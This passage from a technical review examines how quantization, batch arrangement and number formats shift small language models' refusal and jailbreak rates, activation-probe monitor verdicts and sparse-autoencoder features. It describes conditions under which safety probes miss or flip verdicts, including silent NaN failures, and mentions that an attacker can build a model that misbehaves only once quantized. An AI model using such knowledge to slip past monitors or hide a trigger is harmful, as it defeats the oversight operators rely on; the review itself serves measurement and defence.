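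Small models often choose by position, which is part of the explanation. SmolLM2-135M scored 97.5% when the correct answer came first and 0.5% when it came second, so its score is almost useless as a measure of knowledge. Quantization to 4 bits made five of the eight models pick the first option more often and the other three less often. If the correct answer always comes first, a change in this preference looks like a change in accuracy. Averaging over both orders cancels the preference on questions with two options, but SmolLM2-1.7B still lost 7.3 points, so position can't be the whole explanation.

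The disagreement was also too large to be noise. Abbas and colleagues compared cloze and lettered scoring across 64 combinations of model, precision and test. The effects of quantization under the two rules correlated at only 0.10, whereas random error alone would have lowered the correlation only to about 0.77. Different versions of cloze scoring also often disagreed. Under the per-token rule, 4-bit quantization significantly changed six models' HaluEval scores, but none of these effects remained significant in the same direction under both of the other cloze rules tested. We should therefore be cautious about any claim that quantization makes a small model hallucinate more or less if it rests on a single scoring rule.

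### When rearranging a batch matters as much as quantization

Abbas and colleagues also found that the results of LLM.int8() depended on how they arranged items in a batch. They tested six models on 500 HaluEval items. When they changed only the batches, between 0.8% and 6.4% of the 8-bit answers changed, compared with at most 0.6% in fp16. No answers changed when they repeated the same arrangement.

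Depending on the model, rearranging the batch changed between 57% and 119% as many answers as quantizing the model from fp16 to 8 bits had. An evaluator who lists the answers that 8-bit quantization changed might therefore get a largely different list from the same model with another batch order.

Rounding activations to 8 bits is enough to make a model's answers depend on the batch, even without a batch-wide choice of outliers or scale. LLM.int8() normally uses the whole batch to pick out the activation entries that contain outliers, which seemed a likely cause of the dependence. When Abbas and colleagues turned this step off, so that the method quantized each token's activations separately, the dependence remained in five of the six models. When they kept the activations in 16 bits, it fell to the fp16 level in all six. NF4 also leaves activations in 16 bits, and rearranging the batch changed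 at most 0.4% of the answers under NF4.

Refusals were affected too. In fp16, shuffling the AdvBench prompts changed the keyword label on one of SmolLM2-1.7B's 520 responses. At 8 bits it changed 35, of which 15 were refusals only in the original order and 20 only in the shuffled order. These changes mostly cancelled, so the refusal rate was reliable here even though many individual labels were not. The model refused 9.2 points more often at 8 bits than in fp16 with one order and 10.0 points more often with the other.

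### Is 4-bit quantization safety-neutral?

In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) conclude that 4-bit quantization usually doesn't weaken safety. They tested nine models from six families at six temperatures and used a panel of six models to judge about 322,000 responses. Their 4-bit versions used AWQ, a method that tries to protect the most important weights from rounding error. Attack success stayed the same or fell in seven of the nine models. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, which had the weakest safety to begin with and whose attack success rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Raising the temperature caused more problems than quantization. In vulnerable models, average attack success often changed only modestly, but Prasad and Pal's measure of unstable decisions reached 53% at temperature 1.

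*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It reports that all four quantization methods tested on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct made the models less safe. For Llama, the reported attack success rate rose from 0.3% before quantization to 42.4% after 4-bit AWQ.

Those two percentages come from different tests, however. The 42.4% comes from an attack that looks for sampling settings under which the model complies, and the 0.3% does not. Chen and colleagues also ran the attack on the original models, which gives a fairer comparison:

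| Sampling setting in the attack | Llama-2-7B-Chat, fp16 → 4-bit AWQ | Gemma-7B-Instruct, fp16 → 4-bit AWQ |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.95 | 29.8% → 37.1% | 9.4% → 15.2% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 25.8% → 30.3% | 9.3% → 15.0% |
| Only the 200 most likely tokens | 18.2% → 35.0% | 9.6% → 15.4% |
| Most likely tokens up to a total probability of 0.7 | 25.1% → 42.4% | 10.4% → 17.9% |

AWQ still made both models less safe, by 4.5 to 17.3 points for Llama and 5.7 to 7.5 points for Gemma. But most of the apparent rise from 0.3% to 42.4% came from the attack, which succeeded 25.1% of the time on the unquantized model. This makes the two studies' results more consistent, since Prasad and Pal also found that sampling mattered more than quantization.

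The other three methods that Chen and colleagues tested involve extra training, so their results can't be attributed to rounding alone. With a harmless training set, the 4-bit Llama models had attack success rates between 16.9% and 42.3%. With ten harmful examples, the rates rose to between 71.2% and 85.3%. These figures are weak evidence about whether moving a model to a 4-bit serving stack is safe, because an operator who only rounds the weights doesn't do any such training.

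Some disagreement remains after these corrections. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability of Large Language Models* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) used four benchmarks, checked results with human assessments, and found that the effects of quantization methods varied between models. According to Kaya, it found no method that was consistently the safest. Kaya also summarizes Kadadekar's *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026), which found that refusal rates changed by up to 57 points in some quantized copies, but by no more than 3 in any copy that used one popular 4-bit format.

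### Why do 4-bit copies of similar models shift in opposite directions?

Kaya tried to explain these conflicting results by comparing three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their quantized copies. One test gave the models 400 jailbreak prompts. Another gave them harmful requests and forced each reply to begin with eight tokens of a compliant answer, to see whether the model would continue the answer or refuse.

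The copies Kaya made with ordinary 4-bit rounding shifted in different directions. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of the jailbreak prompts in bf16 and 34.8% at 4 bits. Qwen2.5-3B showed no significant change on those prompts, but its rate of harmful replies after a forced start rose from 18.0% to 24.2%. Qwen3-4B didn't change significantly on either test.

Llama's 4-bit copy also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak than the original model did, while refusing about as many plainly worded safe requests. The copy apparently became more likely to refuse requests in that style without getting better at recognizing harm, so its extra refusals don't show that it is safer.

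To find out what determined the direction, Kaya treated the rounding error as something that could be rescaled. If $W$ stands for the original weights and $E$ for the error that 4-bit rounding adds, then

$$W_a = W + aE$$

is the original model when $a=0$ and the 4-bit one when $a=1$. Setting $a=-1$ reverses every error without changing its size. Kaya also made copies with random errors of the same size, either by shuffling the real errors within small groups of weights or by drawing new ones.

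On average, the random errors did not produce the same shifts as the real ones, as they should have if these models simply reacted to any disturbance by refusing more or less. They changed Qwen's rate of harmful replies by only 0.4 points and Llama's compliance by only −1.1 points. Reversing the real error moved each model in the opposite direction to quantization, by −3.0 points for Qwen and +3.7 for Llama. Neither reversed shift is statistically significant alone, but both differ clearly from the shifts under the real error, and the effect grew almost in proportion to $a$. These results fit a simple model in which a fixed error in the weights shifts the refusal token's lead by a fixed amount.

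The evidence is weaker for Llama than for Qwen. Kaya made only three shuffled copies of each model, and compliance in the Llama copies changed by −7.3, −1.0 and −6.0 points. The average is almost half the real shift, so some of Llama's change may be a more general reaction to errors of this kind.

The choice of quantization method also matters, because each method leaves a different error in the weights. Kaya tested several methods on the two models that had shifted.

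| Quantized copy | Qwen2.5-3B, harmful replies after a forced start, in points | Llama-3.2-3B, compliance with jailbreaks, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| 4-bit, ordinary rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| 4-bit, AWQ | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| 4-bit, MXFP4 (a floating-point format) | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| 4-bit, Q4_K_M (a llama.cpp format) | −1.2 | +2.5 |

Two accurate audits could seem to contradict each other if they tested different 4-bit formats and their authors drew conclusions about "4-bit quantization" in general. An auditor who tested only AWQ would find that Qwen's refusals were weaker and Llama's were unaffected. One who tested only MXFP4 would find that Llama complied with far fewer jailbreaks and that Qwen's refusals were unaffected.

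The 8-bit copies show why a changed label on a single prompt is poor evidence of a safety problem. After a forced start, the judge's label changed on 3.0% to 10.1% of prompts, depending on the model, but none of the three overall rates changed by more than 1.2 points.

### The same replies, three different effect sizes

The choice of judge could also affect Kaya's results. For Qwen's 4-bit copy after a forced start, the measured rise in harmful replies was 6.2 points with a judge model, 11.0 with Llama Guard, and 19.4 with human labels. Harmful replies rose by all three measures, but the largest estimate is about three times the smallest.

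Much of the difference probably comes from a limit of 128 tokens per reply. Qwen often began with a few refusal-like sentences, then started to comply and ran out of tokens. The judge model usually labeled a reply harmful only if it contained the harmful content, while the human annotator labeled it harmful once it had clearly begun to provide that content. Kaya was the only annotator, and the human estimate has a wide confidence interval, from 6.0 to 33.4 points, so its direction is better established than its size.

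Studies of quantization also measure "safety" in several different ways. A fall in refusals, a rise in harmful answers and a rise in attack success can differ in size on the same responses, as Abbas and colleagues' figures of 4.7 and 2.6 points show. Some of the apparent disagreement between Prasad and Pal's results and those of Chen and colleagues may therefore come from their judges, as well as from their different models and attacks. Nobody seems to have rescored both sets of responses with one judge, so we can't say how much of it does.

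Some shifts may be large because the model was already close to the line between refusing and complying. SmolLM3-3B complied with 18.5% of attacks before quantization and with many more afterward, while Qwen2.5-1.5B refused almost everything in Abbas and colleagues' tests and barely changed. An attack can move a model that usually refuses closer to that line, which would explain why Llama-2-7B-Chat looked robust in an ordinary test but fragile under Chen and colleagues' attack. If this explanation is right, it helps predict where large shifts will occur, but not their direction.

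Ordinary quality checks don't reliably predict these shifts either. When Kaya applied only half of the 4-bit rounding error to Llama-3.2-3B, the probability it gave to normal text barely changed, but its compliance with jailbreak prompts fell by 5.8 points. The same problem can arise when an operator quantizes only the KV cache. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou tested eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, while its perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, rose by only 3%. The bit width at which refusals began to collapse differed by as much as four bits between model families, so Xu and colleagues found no setting that was safe for every model.

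These shifts were all accidental, but Kaya notes that an attacker can build a model that behaves safely at full precision and misbehaves only after someone quantizes it.

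## Do activation probes give the same verdict on another stack?

An activation probe's score can differ between stacks even when the response text is identical, unlike refusal rates and attack success rates, which change only if the text does.

To train a probe, researchers run labelled examples through the model, save the activations at a chosen layer, and fit a small classifier that predicts the labels. The saved activations often come from a single machine and number format. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026), for example, computed them in bf16 on one A800 GPU, in batches of two or four. The probe's weights stay fixed after training, even if an operator uses the probe on a server with larger batches, another number format or another kind of chip.

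The simplest probe computes a score $s = w^\top x + b$ from an activation vector $x$ and flags the text if the score is above zero. If a new stack changes the activations by $\delta$, the score becomes

$$s' = w^\top(x+\delta)+b = s + w^\top\delta.$$

The verdict flips only if adding $w^\top\delta$ changes the score's sign. A change of −0.1 flips the verdict for an example that scores 0.05 but not for one that scores 2.

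### Monitors that read prompts and monitors that read replies

Several developers now use probes as monitors in production. Anthropic found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the monitored model. In the study behind Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini, Kramár and colleagues cover only the user's input and leave probes on the model's output to future work.

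OpenAI also uses activation classifiers to monitor text as a model generates it. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), they inspect "every sampled token" in some work that involves tools and send possible concerns to automated investigators. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes probes as the first of four monitoring layers. OpenAI tunes them to catch as many risks as possible, accepts some false alarms, and sends a random 5% of the activity they don't flag for further review.

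In systems like these, a probe's verdict is often not final. Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade with two thresholds, in which a language model checks any input whose probe score falls between them. The cascade made fewer errors than the language model alone, while using the language model on less than 10% of inputs. A small numerical change can move a borderline input into or out of the range that the language model checks. To turn a pass into a flag without that check, the change would have to move the score across the whole range.

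### Testing 768 probes across stacks

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured how often a probe's verdict flips when the batch size or number format changes. The study ran Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B each at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 in fp32, bf16 and fp16. The probes classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and text messages as spam or not spam.

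After each prompt, the model generated 20 tokens with greedy decoding. Khatri saved activations at four depths, for the last token of the prompt and for generated tokens 5, 10 and 20. For each combination of model, task, number format, depth and position, Khatri trained three probes, one linear and two small neural networks, always on activations from batches of four. This produced 768 usable probes.

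Khatri then tested every probe on activations from the other configurations, using the same test examples. Retraining all the probes on the same saved activations reproduced every accuracy score exactly, so any difference had to come from the activations. To count how many verdicts flipped, Khatri took last-layer probes, ran each on two sets of activations for the same examples, and compared the verdicts example by example.

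### Why bf16 activations move eight times as far

Khatri measured the change in an activation vector as a relative distance,

$$\frac{\lVert x_a-x_b\rVert}{\lVert x_a\rVert},$$

where $x_a$ and $x_b$ come from two runs on the same text. The table gives the median distance at the last prompt token when only the batch size changed.

| Model | bf16 | fp16 | fp32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3% | 0.17% | 0 |
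| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 0.13% | 0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.49% | no usable result | about 0.00005% |

For Llama and Qwen, the bf16 distances are almost eight times the fp16 ones. Rounding alone should produce about this ratio, since fp16's three extra mantissa bits make its steps $2^3 = 8$ times finer. A typical entry in the vector differed by two to four steps in both formats.

For Gemma, changing the batch size within bf16 moved the activations slightly further than switching from fp32 to bf16 did (0.49% against 0.44%). This makes sense because two bf16 runs each have their own rounding error, while an fp32 run has almost none. If the two bf16 errors were unrelated and equally large, the bf16 runs would be about $\sqrt{2}$ (1.4) times as far from each other as from the fp32 run. The actual ratio was 1.1, so the bf16 runs probably shared some of their error.

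The distance did not grow steadily with batch size. Runs with batches of 4 and 16 were about as far apart as runs with batches of 4 and 8. Changing the batch size seems to produce a new set of random-looking rounding errors rather than push the activations further in one direction. The error also grew little with depth, with later layers typically only 1.6 times as noisy as the third.

### Few verdicts flip at the prompt

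A 1% change in the activations almost never changed a verdict at the prompt. Across all pairs of runs, 0.076% of verdicts flipped, or about one in 1,300. The largest change in any probe's accuracy was 0.47 percentage points, or five of the 1,066 film-review sentences in the test set.

Larger rounding errors flipped more verdicts. Changing the batch size flipped 0.14% of prompt verdicts in bf16, 0.018% in fp16 and none in fp32. The ratio between bf16 and fp16 is again about eight. We would expect this if scores are spread fairly evenly near the boundary, because an error eight times larger can then move about eight times as many scores across it.

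Khatri also cites *Do All LLMs Know When They're Being Harmful?*, an August 2026 study by Khatri and Dun Li Chan that reproduced safety probes across several model families. Khatri and Chan reported that batch size had little effect on prompt activations. This agrees with the low flip rate at the prompt and extends the observation to harm detection. However, the two studies share an author, so an independent replication would be stronger evidence. Khatri presents the measurements on generated text as an addition to the earlier work.

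### When the model writes something else

Verdicts flipped much more often when the probes read generated tokens. In bf16, changing the batch size gave a different first token on 2.1% of prompts, and by token 20 the two runs had different tokens in 25% of cases. In fp16 the figures were 0.4% and 3.6%, and in fp32 no token changed.

The next table separates examples where the two runs chose the same tokens from examples where they diverged. It combines changes in batch size with changes in number format.

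| Position of the probe | All verdicts that flipped | Flipped where the text matched | Flipped where the text diverged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| Generated token 5 | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| Generated token 10 | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| Generated token 20 | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

At token 20, about a fifth of the examples had diverged, and they produced about 96% of the flips. Where the text matched, the flip rate stayed close to its level at the prompt. Part of the small remaining difference may come from divergences that Khatri missed by comparing tokens only at the four positions in the table.

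The last column rises largely because it includes every example that diverged at any of the four positions, even if the texts were still identical when the probe read them. Only 33% of those examples had diverged by token 5. If about 13% of verdicts flip once the texts have diverged, we would expect roughly 4% of the whole group to flip at token 5, close to the 3.75% that Khatri measured.

If a probe's verdict changes between two runs that produced the same text, the change is a measurement error, caused by rounding that moves the probe's score across the decision boundary. Both verdicts can be correct when the text differs. For example, a user might ask how to get into a locked account. One run explains the official recovery process, while another picks a different word where two were almost equally likely and goes on to explain how to guess the password. A monitor for harmful replies should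 flag only the second reply, so its change of verdict reflects a real change in the model's behaviour.

Unlike in this example, the correct label in Khatri's tasks depended only on the prompt. A positive film review kept its label whatever the model wrote after it, so when a verdict flipped, one of the two verdicts was wrong. Diverged texts gave the probes different evidence about the prompt, but the probes were about as accurate on them as on matching texts, with an average difference of less than 0.2 points at each generated position.

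For a monitor that judges the reply itself, the correct label can change along with the text, so we can't use the 12.9% figure as its error rate. The finding that flips come from changes in the text seems more likely to generalize. Among diverged examples, the flip rate at token 20 stayed between 12.5% and 15.8% for every kind of numerical change that caused any divergence, so the stack mainly determined how often the text changed.

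This could matter more for long replies. Khatri stopped at 20 tokens, when most pairs still agreed, but the reasoning models that Yuan and colleagues tested in bf16 almost never wrote the same long response in every setup. If a probe near the end of such a response behaved like the ones in Khatri's study, about one verdict in eight would differ between stacks. Nobody has tested that extrapolation, and a later token may carry more or less information about what the probe is meant to detect.

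### Why accuracy hides the changed verdicts

Flips from right to wrong and from wrong to right cancel out in a probe's accuracy, as they do in benchmark scores. At token 20, the average flip rate of 2.76% would mean about 29 changed verdicts on the 1,066 film-review sentences. If 16 became wrong and 13 became right, accuracy would fall by three examples, or 0.3 points, which is close to the average change of 0.31 points that Khatri found.

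The flips were also roughly balanced in direction. At token 20, 6,671 verdicts changed from negative to positive and 6,813 changed from positive to negative. We should expect this when two runs differ only in batch size, because such runs are interchangeable. For a monitor, it would mean that, over many examples, the flips add roughly as many errors (false alarms and missed detections) as they remove.

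The probes' ranking of examples was also stable. Khatri measured it with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. On average, it changed by at most 0.05 points between runs. These measures are reassuring about a monitor's overall quality, but they are less useful for judging whether a particular conversation would have triggered an alarm on another stack.

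### Why is the next token more fragile than the probe?

The same disturbance changed the model's next token far more often than it changed the probes' verdicts. When Khatri changed the batch size in bf16, 0.14% of probe verdicts at the prompt flipped, but the next token changed for 2.1% of prompts, which is 15 times as often from the same activations.

The difference arises because near-ties are more common when a language model picks a token than when a probe classifies an activation. A probe has one boundary, and training pushes the two classes away from it. A language model chooses from a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens or more, and several of them may continue a sentence equally well.

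A monitor that compares an activation with its nearest neighbours among stored examples would probably be less stable than these probes. When the batch size changed in bf16, about 95% of a prompt activation's ten nearest neighbours stayed the same, but by token 20 only about 45% did. Small errors can reorder neighbours that are almost equally close, even when the overall arrangement of the examples barely changes.

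### When the activations don't fit in fp16

Khatri had to discard Gemma-3-4B's fp16 results because some of the model's residual-stream activations exceed 65,504, the largest finite fp16 value. An fp16 computation replaces them with infinity, and later operations, such as dividing infinity by infinity, produce NaN ("not a number"). Every activation Khatri saved from the middle layer onwards was NaN, and so was every logit.

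The failure doesn't occur in bf16, which has a much wider range. Switching from bf16 to fp16 to reduce rounding noise would make Llama's activations less noisy but Gemma's unusable.

A monitor could miss this failure. A probe that flags scores above a threshold would flag nothing, because in standard floating-point arithmetic NaN is never greater than a number. In Khatri's runs the generated text was also meaningless, which an operator would probably notice.

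Storage can cause a less visible version of the problem. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* computed activations in bf16 and saved them in fp16, which loses no precision for values of ordinary size. With Gemma-3-4B, however, this would probably save the largest activations as infinity, while the model's text would still be normal. Khatri saved all activations in fp32.

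### Reading activations from a sharded model

Tensor parallelism can cause a much larger error than rounding if a hook copies the activations at the wrong moment. In a row-parallel layer, the residual stream is complete only after the all-reduce, when it equals

$$x' = x + \sum_{i=1}^{C} p_i,$$

where $x$ is its value before the layer's contribution and $p_i$ is the partial result from chip $i$.

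If one entry of the vector has $x = 1$ and two chips compute partial results of 3 and −2.5, that entry in the residual stream should become 1.5. A hook that reads the first chip's result before the all-reduce gets 3. Adding $x$ would give 4, which is also wrong. A more precise number format wouldn't correct either value, because the second chip's contribution is missing.

The mistake is easy to overlook because each partial result has as many entries as the full vector, so the probe runs on it without an error. The mismatch is more obvious with a column-parallel layer, where each chip holds only some of the entries and the vector is too short for the probe.

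After the all-reduce, a hook can copy the complete sum. Alternatively, each chip could apply a linear probe's weights to its own part and the chips could add up the scores, because

$$w^\top x' = w^\top x + \sum_{i=1}^{C} w^\top p_i.$$

This shortcut doesn't work for a probe with a hidden layer or for a sparse autoencoder, because both apply nonlinear functions such as ReLU. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(3)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-2.5)$ is 3, but $\mathrm{ReLU}(3-2.5)$ is 0.5.

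Even a correctly placed hook will record slightly different activations when the number of chips changes. Khatri did not test tensor parallelism, so we don't know whether it would change more probe verdicts than a change of batch size would.

### Conditions that the probe study did not cover

Khatri's largest batch held 16 examples. A busy server may process far more requests at once, which can make it use different kernels. The models were also small and dense, so the study did not cover the larger changes that occur when rounding changes which expert a mixture-of-experts model uses. Nobody has published a comparable test on frontier models, the ones developers most want to monitor.

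Quantizing the weights could cause more flips in one direction than the other, because the error in the weights is fixed and may give $w^\top\delta$ the same sign on many similar prompts. A probe trained on the 16-bit model could then raise too many or too few alarms on the 4-bit model.

The choice of threshold also matters. Most chatbot traffic is harmless, so an operator may allow a probe to raise a false alarm on only one harmless request in several thousand. Khatri found that detection changed by at most 0.34 points on average at a false-positive rate of 1%, but the test sets, with 804 and 1,066 examples, were too small to measure much lower rates. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive to stack differences in practice because they work on harder examples, which tend to lie closer to the decision boundary.

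Results on harm detection suggest that many examples are indeed hard. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), an earlier study by Khatri, Chiquita Prabhu and Omkar Neogi, trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activations to detect harmful content. The probes' F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 99% on one benchmark but only 83% and 84% on two others. Probes that make this many mistakes probably give many examples scores near the threshold.

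The designs of production probes can also differ from those that Khatri tested, which read a single token. One of Kramár and colleagues' designs scores every token in a prompt and keeps the highest score. Rounding could change which of two nearly equal tokens has the highest score, but the final score would barely move:

$$\left|\max_j a_j-\max_j b_j\right| \le \max_j |a_j-b_j|,$$

where $a_j$ and $b_j$ are the scores of token $j$ on the two stacks. Such a probe should therefore tolerate rounding well when the text stays the same. On generated text, one new word with a high score could still change its verdict.

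Khatri trained each probe from one random starting point, so the study can't show whether moving a probe to another stack matters more than retraining it. Kramár and colleagues found that their probes, especially the non-linear ones, varied a lot between starting points. Changes of software may matter more than either. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) reports that when saved probes were rerun in a newer software environment, five of seven matched their earlier detection rates to within two percentage points, but one fell from 82% to 12%. The test had only 40 examples and did not isolate the cause.

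## Do features found in a full-precision model survive quantization?

Quantizing a model's weights to a few bits usually disturbs its activations more than changing the batch size does. This could undermine interpretability work based on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because researchers usually look for features in a full-precision model. If a company serves a 4-bit copy, a feature labelled "text about weapons" might activate on different text.

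### One SAE, two sets of activations

Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, tested this by keeping the SAE frozen and changing only the model's weights. Duan ran the same tokens through an fp16 model and a copy with rounded weights, saved the activations at one layer, and encoded both sets with the original model's SAE. If a feature has the value $x_t$ at token $t$ in the original and $y_t$ in the copy, its score is the correlation between the two patterns:

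$$c = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(x,y)}{\sigma_x\,\sigma_y},$$

where the covariance $\mathrm{cov}(x,y)$ is the average, over all tokens, of the product of the two values' distances from their means, and $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ are the standard deviations of the two patterns.

Duan counts a feature as survived if $c$ is above 0.9, degraded if it is between 0.5 and 0.9, and damaged if it is below 0.5.

Suppose a feature has the values 0, 0, 0, 0, 4, 2 on six tokens in the original and 0, 0, 0, 2, 4, 0 in the copy. The strongest response is still on the fifth token, but the weaker one has moved from the sixth token to the fourth. The correlation is 10/14, or about 0.71, so the feature counts as degraded.

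A simple model shows how much noise each threshold allows. If quantization adds independent noise whose standard deviation is $r$ times the feature's own, then

$$c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}.$$

The score falls below 0.9 when $r$ exceeds about 0.48, and below 0.5 when $r$ exceeds about 1.73. In this model, a feature no longer counts as surviving once the noise is about half as large as the feature's normal variation.

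### From 8 bits to 4

Duan used Pythia-70M, a small research model, and Gemma-2-2B, which is about 30 times larger. The text was about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia for Pythia and 500,000 for Gemma. A negative change in perplexity is an improvement.

| Bits per weight | Pythia features that survived | Gemma features that survived | Gemma features damaged | Change in Gemma's perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
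| 8 | 98.3% | 99.1% | 0% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86.3% | 81.3% | 0% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62.4% | 51.3% | 0% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38.0% | 27.7% | 5.9% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 14.5% | 12.4% | 54.7% | +46.1% |

Operators most often choose 8 or 4 bits. Almost every feature survived at 8 bits, but more than half of Gemma's features were damaged at 4 bits. At the widths in between, most of the features that did not survive were only degraded.

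Features with high peaks survived most often. Duan sorted Gemma's features by their peak value in the original model and found that 92% of the top quarter survived at 6 bits, compared with 5% of the bottom quarter. The figures for Pythia were 96% and 13%. This fits the noise model, since the same amount of noise matters less to a feature with a stronger signal. Given one Gemma feature that survived and one that didn't, a classifier using only four statistics from the full-precision model would rank them correctly 97% of the time. An auditor could therefore estimate which features are at risk before anyone quantizes the model.

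Much of the vulnerability may not be specific to rounding. Duan also pruned the models, setting their smallest weights to zero until perplexity was close to its 6-bit value. Pruning and rounding harmed largely the same features, and the features' damage scores under the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.98.

Feature survival also depended heavily on the layer. In Pythia at 6 bits, 99.95% of features survived at layer 2, compared with 62.4% at layer 4. Accumulated error could explain this, but *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (Chen, Beyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that quantization error grows only slowly with depth in trained models. Each layer also has its own SAE, so the difference may partly reflect how strong each layer's features are.

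For these percentages, Duan counted only features that were active on more than 0.1% of tokens, which left out 56% of Gemma's features and 83% of Pythia's. A feature for requests to build a weapon would rarely be active on Wikipedia articles, so the features that matter most for safety may be among those left out. Rarity alone doesn't seem to make a feature fragile, though, because among features with similar activation strengths, the rarer ones survived somewhat better.

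### Did perplexity really miss the damage?

Gemma's perplexity improved at 7 bits, although 18.7% of its active features had degraded. Duan repeated the measurement on five text samples, and perplexity improved by 6.3% to 6.7% each time. An operator who checked only perplexity would have concluded that the 7-bit model was at least as good as the original.

But the original Gemma predicted text unusually badly in these tests. Its perplexity was 458.5 when Duan split the text into blocks of 256 tokens, and 46.4 with a sliding window of up to 2,048 tokens. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, measured 8.73 for the same model and dataset. They began every window with a start-of-text token, and its absence from Duan's tests could explain much of the difference.

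If something in the setup was already disrupting Gemma's predictions, rounding the weights may have offset part of the problem by chance. Duan suggests that rounding may have acted as mild regularization, but does not establish the mechanism. Perplexity didn't change consistently with the number of bits. It got worse at 8 bits, better at 7 and worse again at 6, though with the sliding window it improved at 6 bits too. In Sathyanarayanan and Xu's tests, by contrast, every quantized version of Gemma had a higher perplexity than the original.

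The result is cleaner but weaker in Pythia. Perplexity rose at every step, by 2.3% at 7 bits and 14.7% at 6 bits, so the damage was partly visible in that metric.

Other work supports the broader claim that a model can keep a good average score while something inside it changes. Sathyanarayanan and Xu rounded activations to 4 bits and found that perplexity nearly always ranked the settings correctly by how much factual knowledge they lost, but understated the loss. In their best-tuned settings, perplexity rose by 6% to 16% while accuracy on factual questions fell by 10% to 23%. In *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026) found something similar in image classifiers, using a method called LIME to map which parts of an image influenced a classifier's decision. For one classifier that stayed accurate at 8 bits, the maps before and after quantization had a correlation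 of only 0.23, compared with 0.99 for another.

### Does a blurred feature still mean the same thing?

The share of features that survive depends heavily on the correlation threshold. For Pythia at 6 bits, it is 80.1% with a threshold of 0.80, 62.4% with 0.90 and 44.4% with 0.95. Gemma's median correlation at 6 bits was 0.903, so about half of its features survived at the 0.90 threshold. That share doesn't show how far the rest fell below the threshold, and none of them had a correlation below 0.5.

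A feature can also keep its meaning when quantization greatly reduces its correlation with its full-precision values. Researchers often label a feature by reading the passages where its value is highest. In the six-token example, the strongest response stayed on the same token, so a researcher who looked only at that token would give the feature the same label before and after quantization. But quantization would cause a monitor that raises an alarm at any value of 1 or more to miss the sixth token and flag the fourth.

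A correlation can also hide a real change because it ignores scale. If quantization halved a feature's value on every token, the correlation would still be 1, but a monitor with a fixed threshold might stop raising alarms. Sathyanarayanan and Xu found that rounding activations tends to lower SAE feature values, while random noise of the same size raises them. Rounding lowers them because small activations become zero.

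Blurring may do more harm when a task needs many features at once. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports that some small quantized models still used rare words correctly but could no longer define them. It suggests that a single blurred feature remains usable, while precise meanings are lost first because they depend on many features together. This would reconcile the gradual decline Duan found with the sharper loss of definitions, but nobody has yet checked it against the models' activations.

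### Would a retrained SAE find the missing features?

A low score could mean that the feature is gone, or only that the frozen SAE no longer detects it reliably. If quantization slightly rotated the direction that represents "text about weapons", for example, the frozen SAE would pick up less of that feature and more of neighbouring ones. A new SAE trained on the quantized model might still recover the feature in full.

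But the model's later layers have much the same problem as the frozen SAE. Their weights were trained to read the original direction, then rounded, with no further training to read the rotated one. A shift large enough to disrupt the SAE may therefore also affect how the model uses the feature, although the later layers could be more tolerant. Either way, the frozen test is the relevant one for an operator who wants to monitor a quantized model with an existing SAE.

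Retraining wouldn't easily settle the question either. Duan cites a 2025 study by Paulo and Belrose, which found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learn substantially different features. A fair test would require training several SAEs on the original model and several on the quantized one, then checking whether features match less often between the two models than within each.

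### Simple rounding and deployed formats

Duan rounded each weight to the nearest level, converted it back to floating point, and ran the model with ordinary kernels. All the weights that feed one output shared a scale. Deployed 4-bit formats often have finer scales or more careful rounding, so they probably preserve more than 12.4% of the features. Sathyanarayanan and Xu quantized both Gemma's weights (with GPTQ) and its activations to 4 bits, and perplexity rose by only 9%. In Duan's test, rounding the weights alone raised perplexity by 46%, but the comparison is rough because the baselines differ.

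A real serving engine may also round activations or the KV cache, which can do damage that Duan's method leaves out. The size and direction of the overall difference are therefore uncertain, and 12.4% isn't a reliable estimate for any particular 4-bit server.

Duan's control run compared the original model with itself, and every active feature had a correlation of 1, so the measuring procedure adds no error of its own. A more useful baseline for a serving stack would be how much the same features move after an ordinary change in batch size, which the control run didn't measure.

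### Why an earlier study found little change

Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, found more reassuring results for two widely used formats, LLM.int8() and NF4. They examined neurons, the individual units inside a layer, and saw no drastic change that would discourage using quantization.

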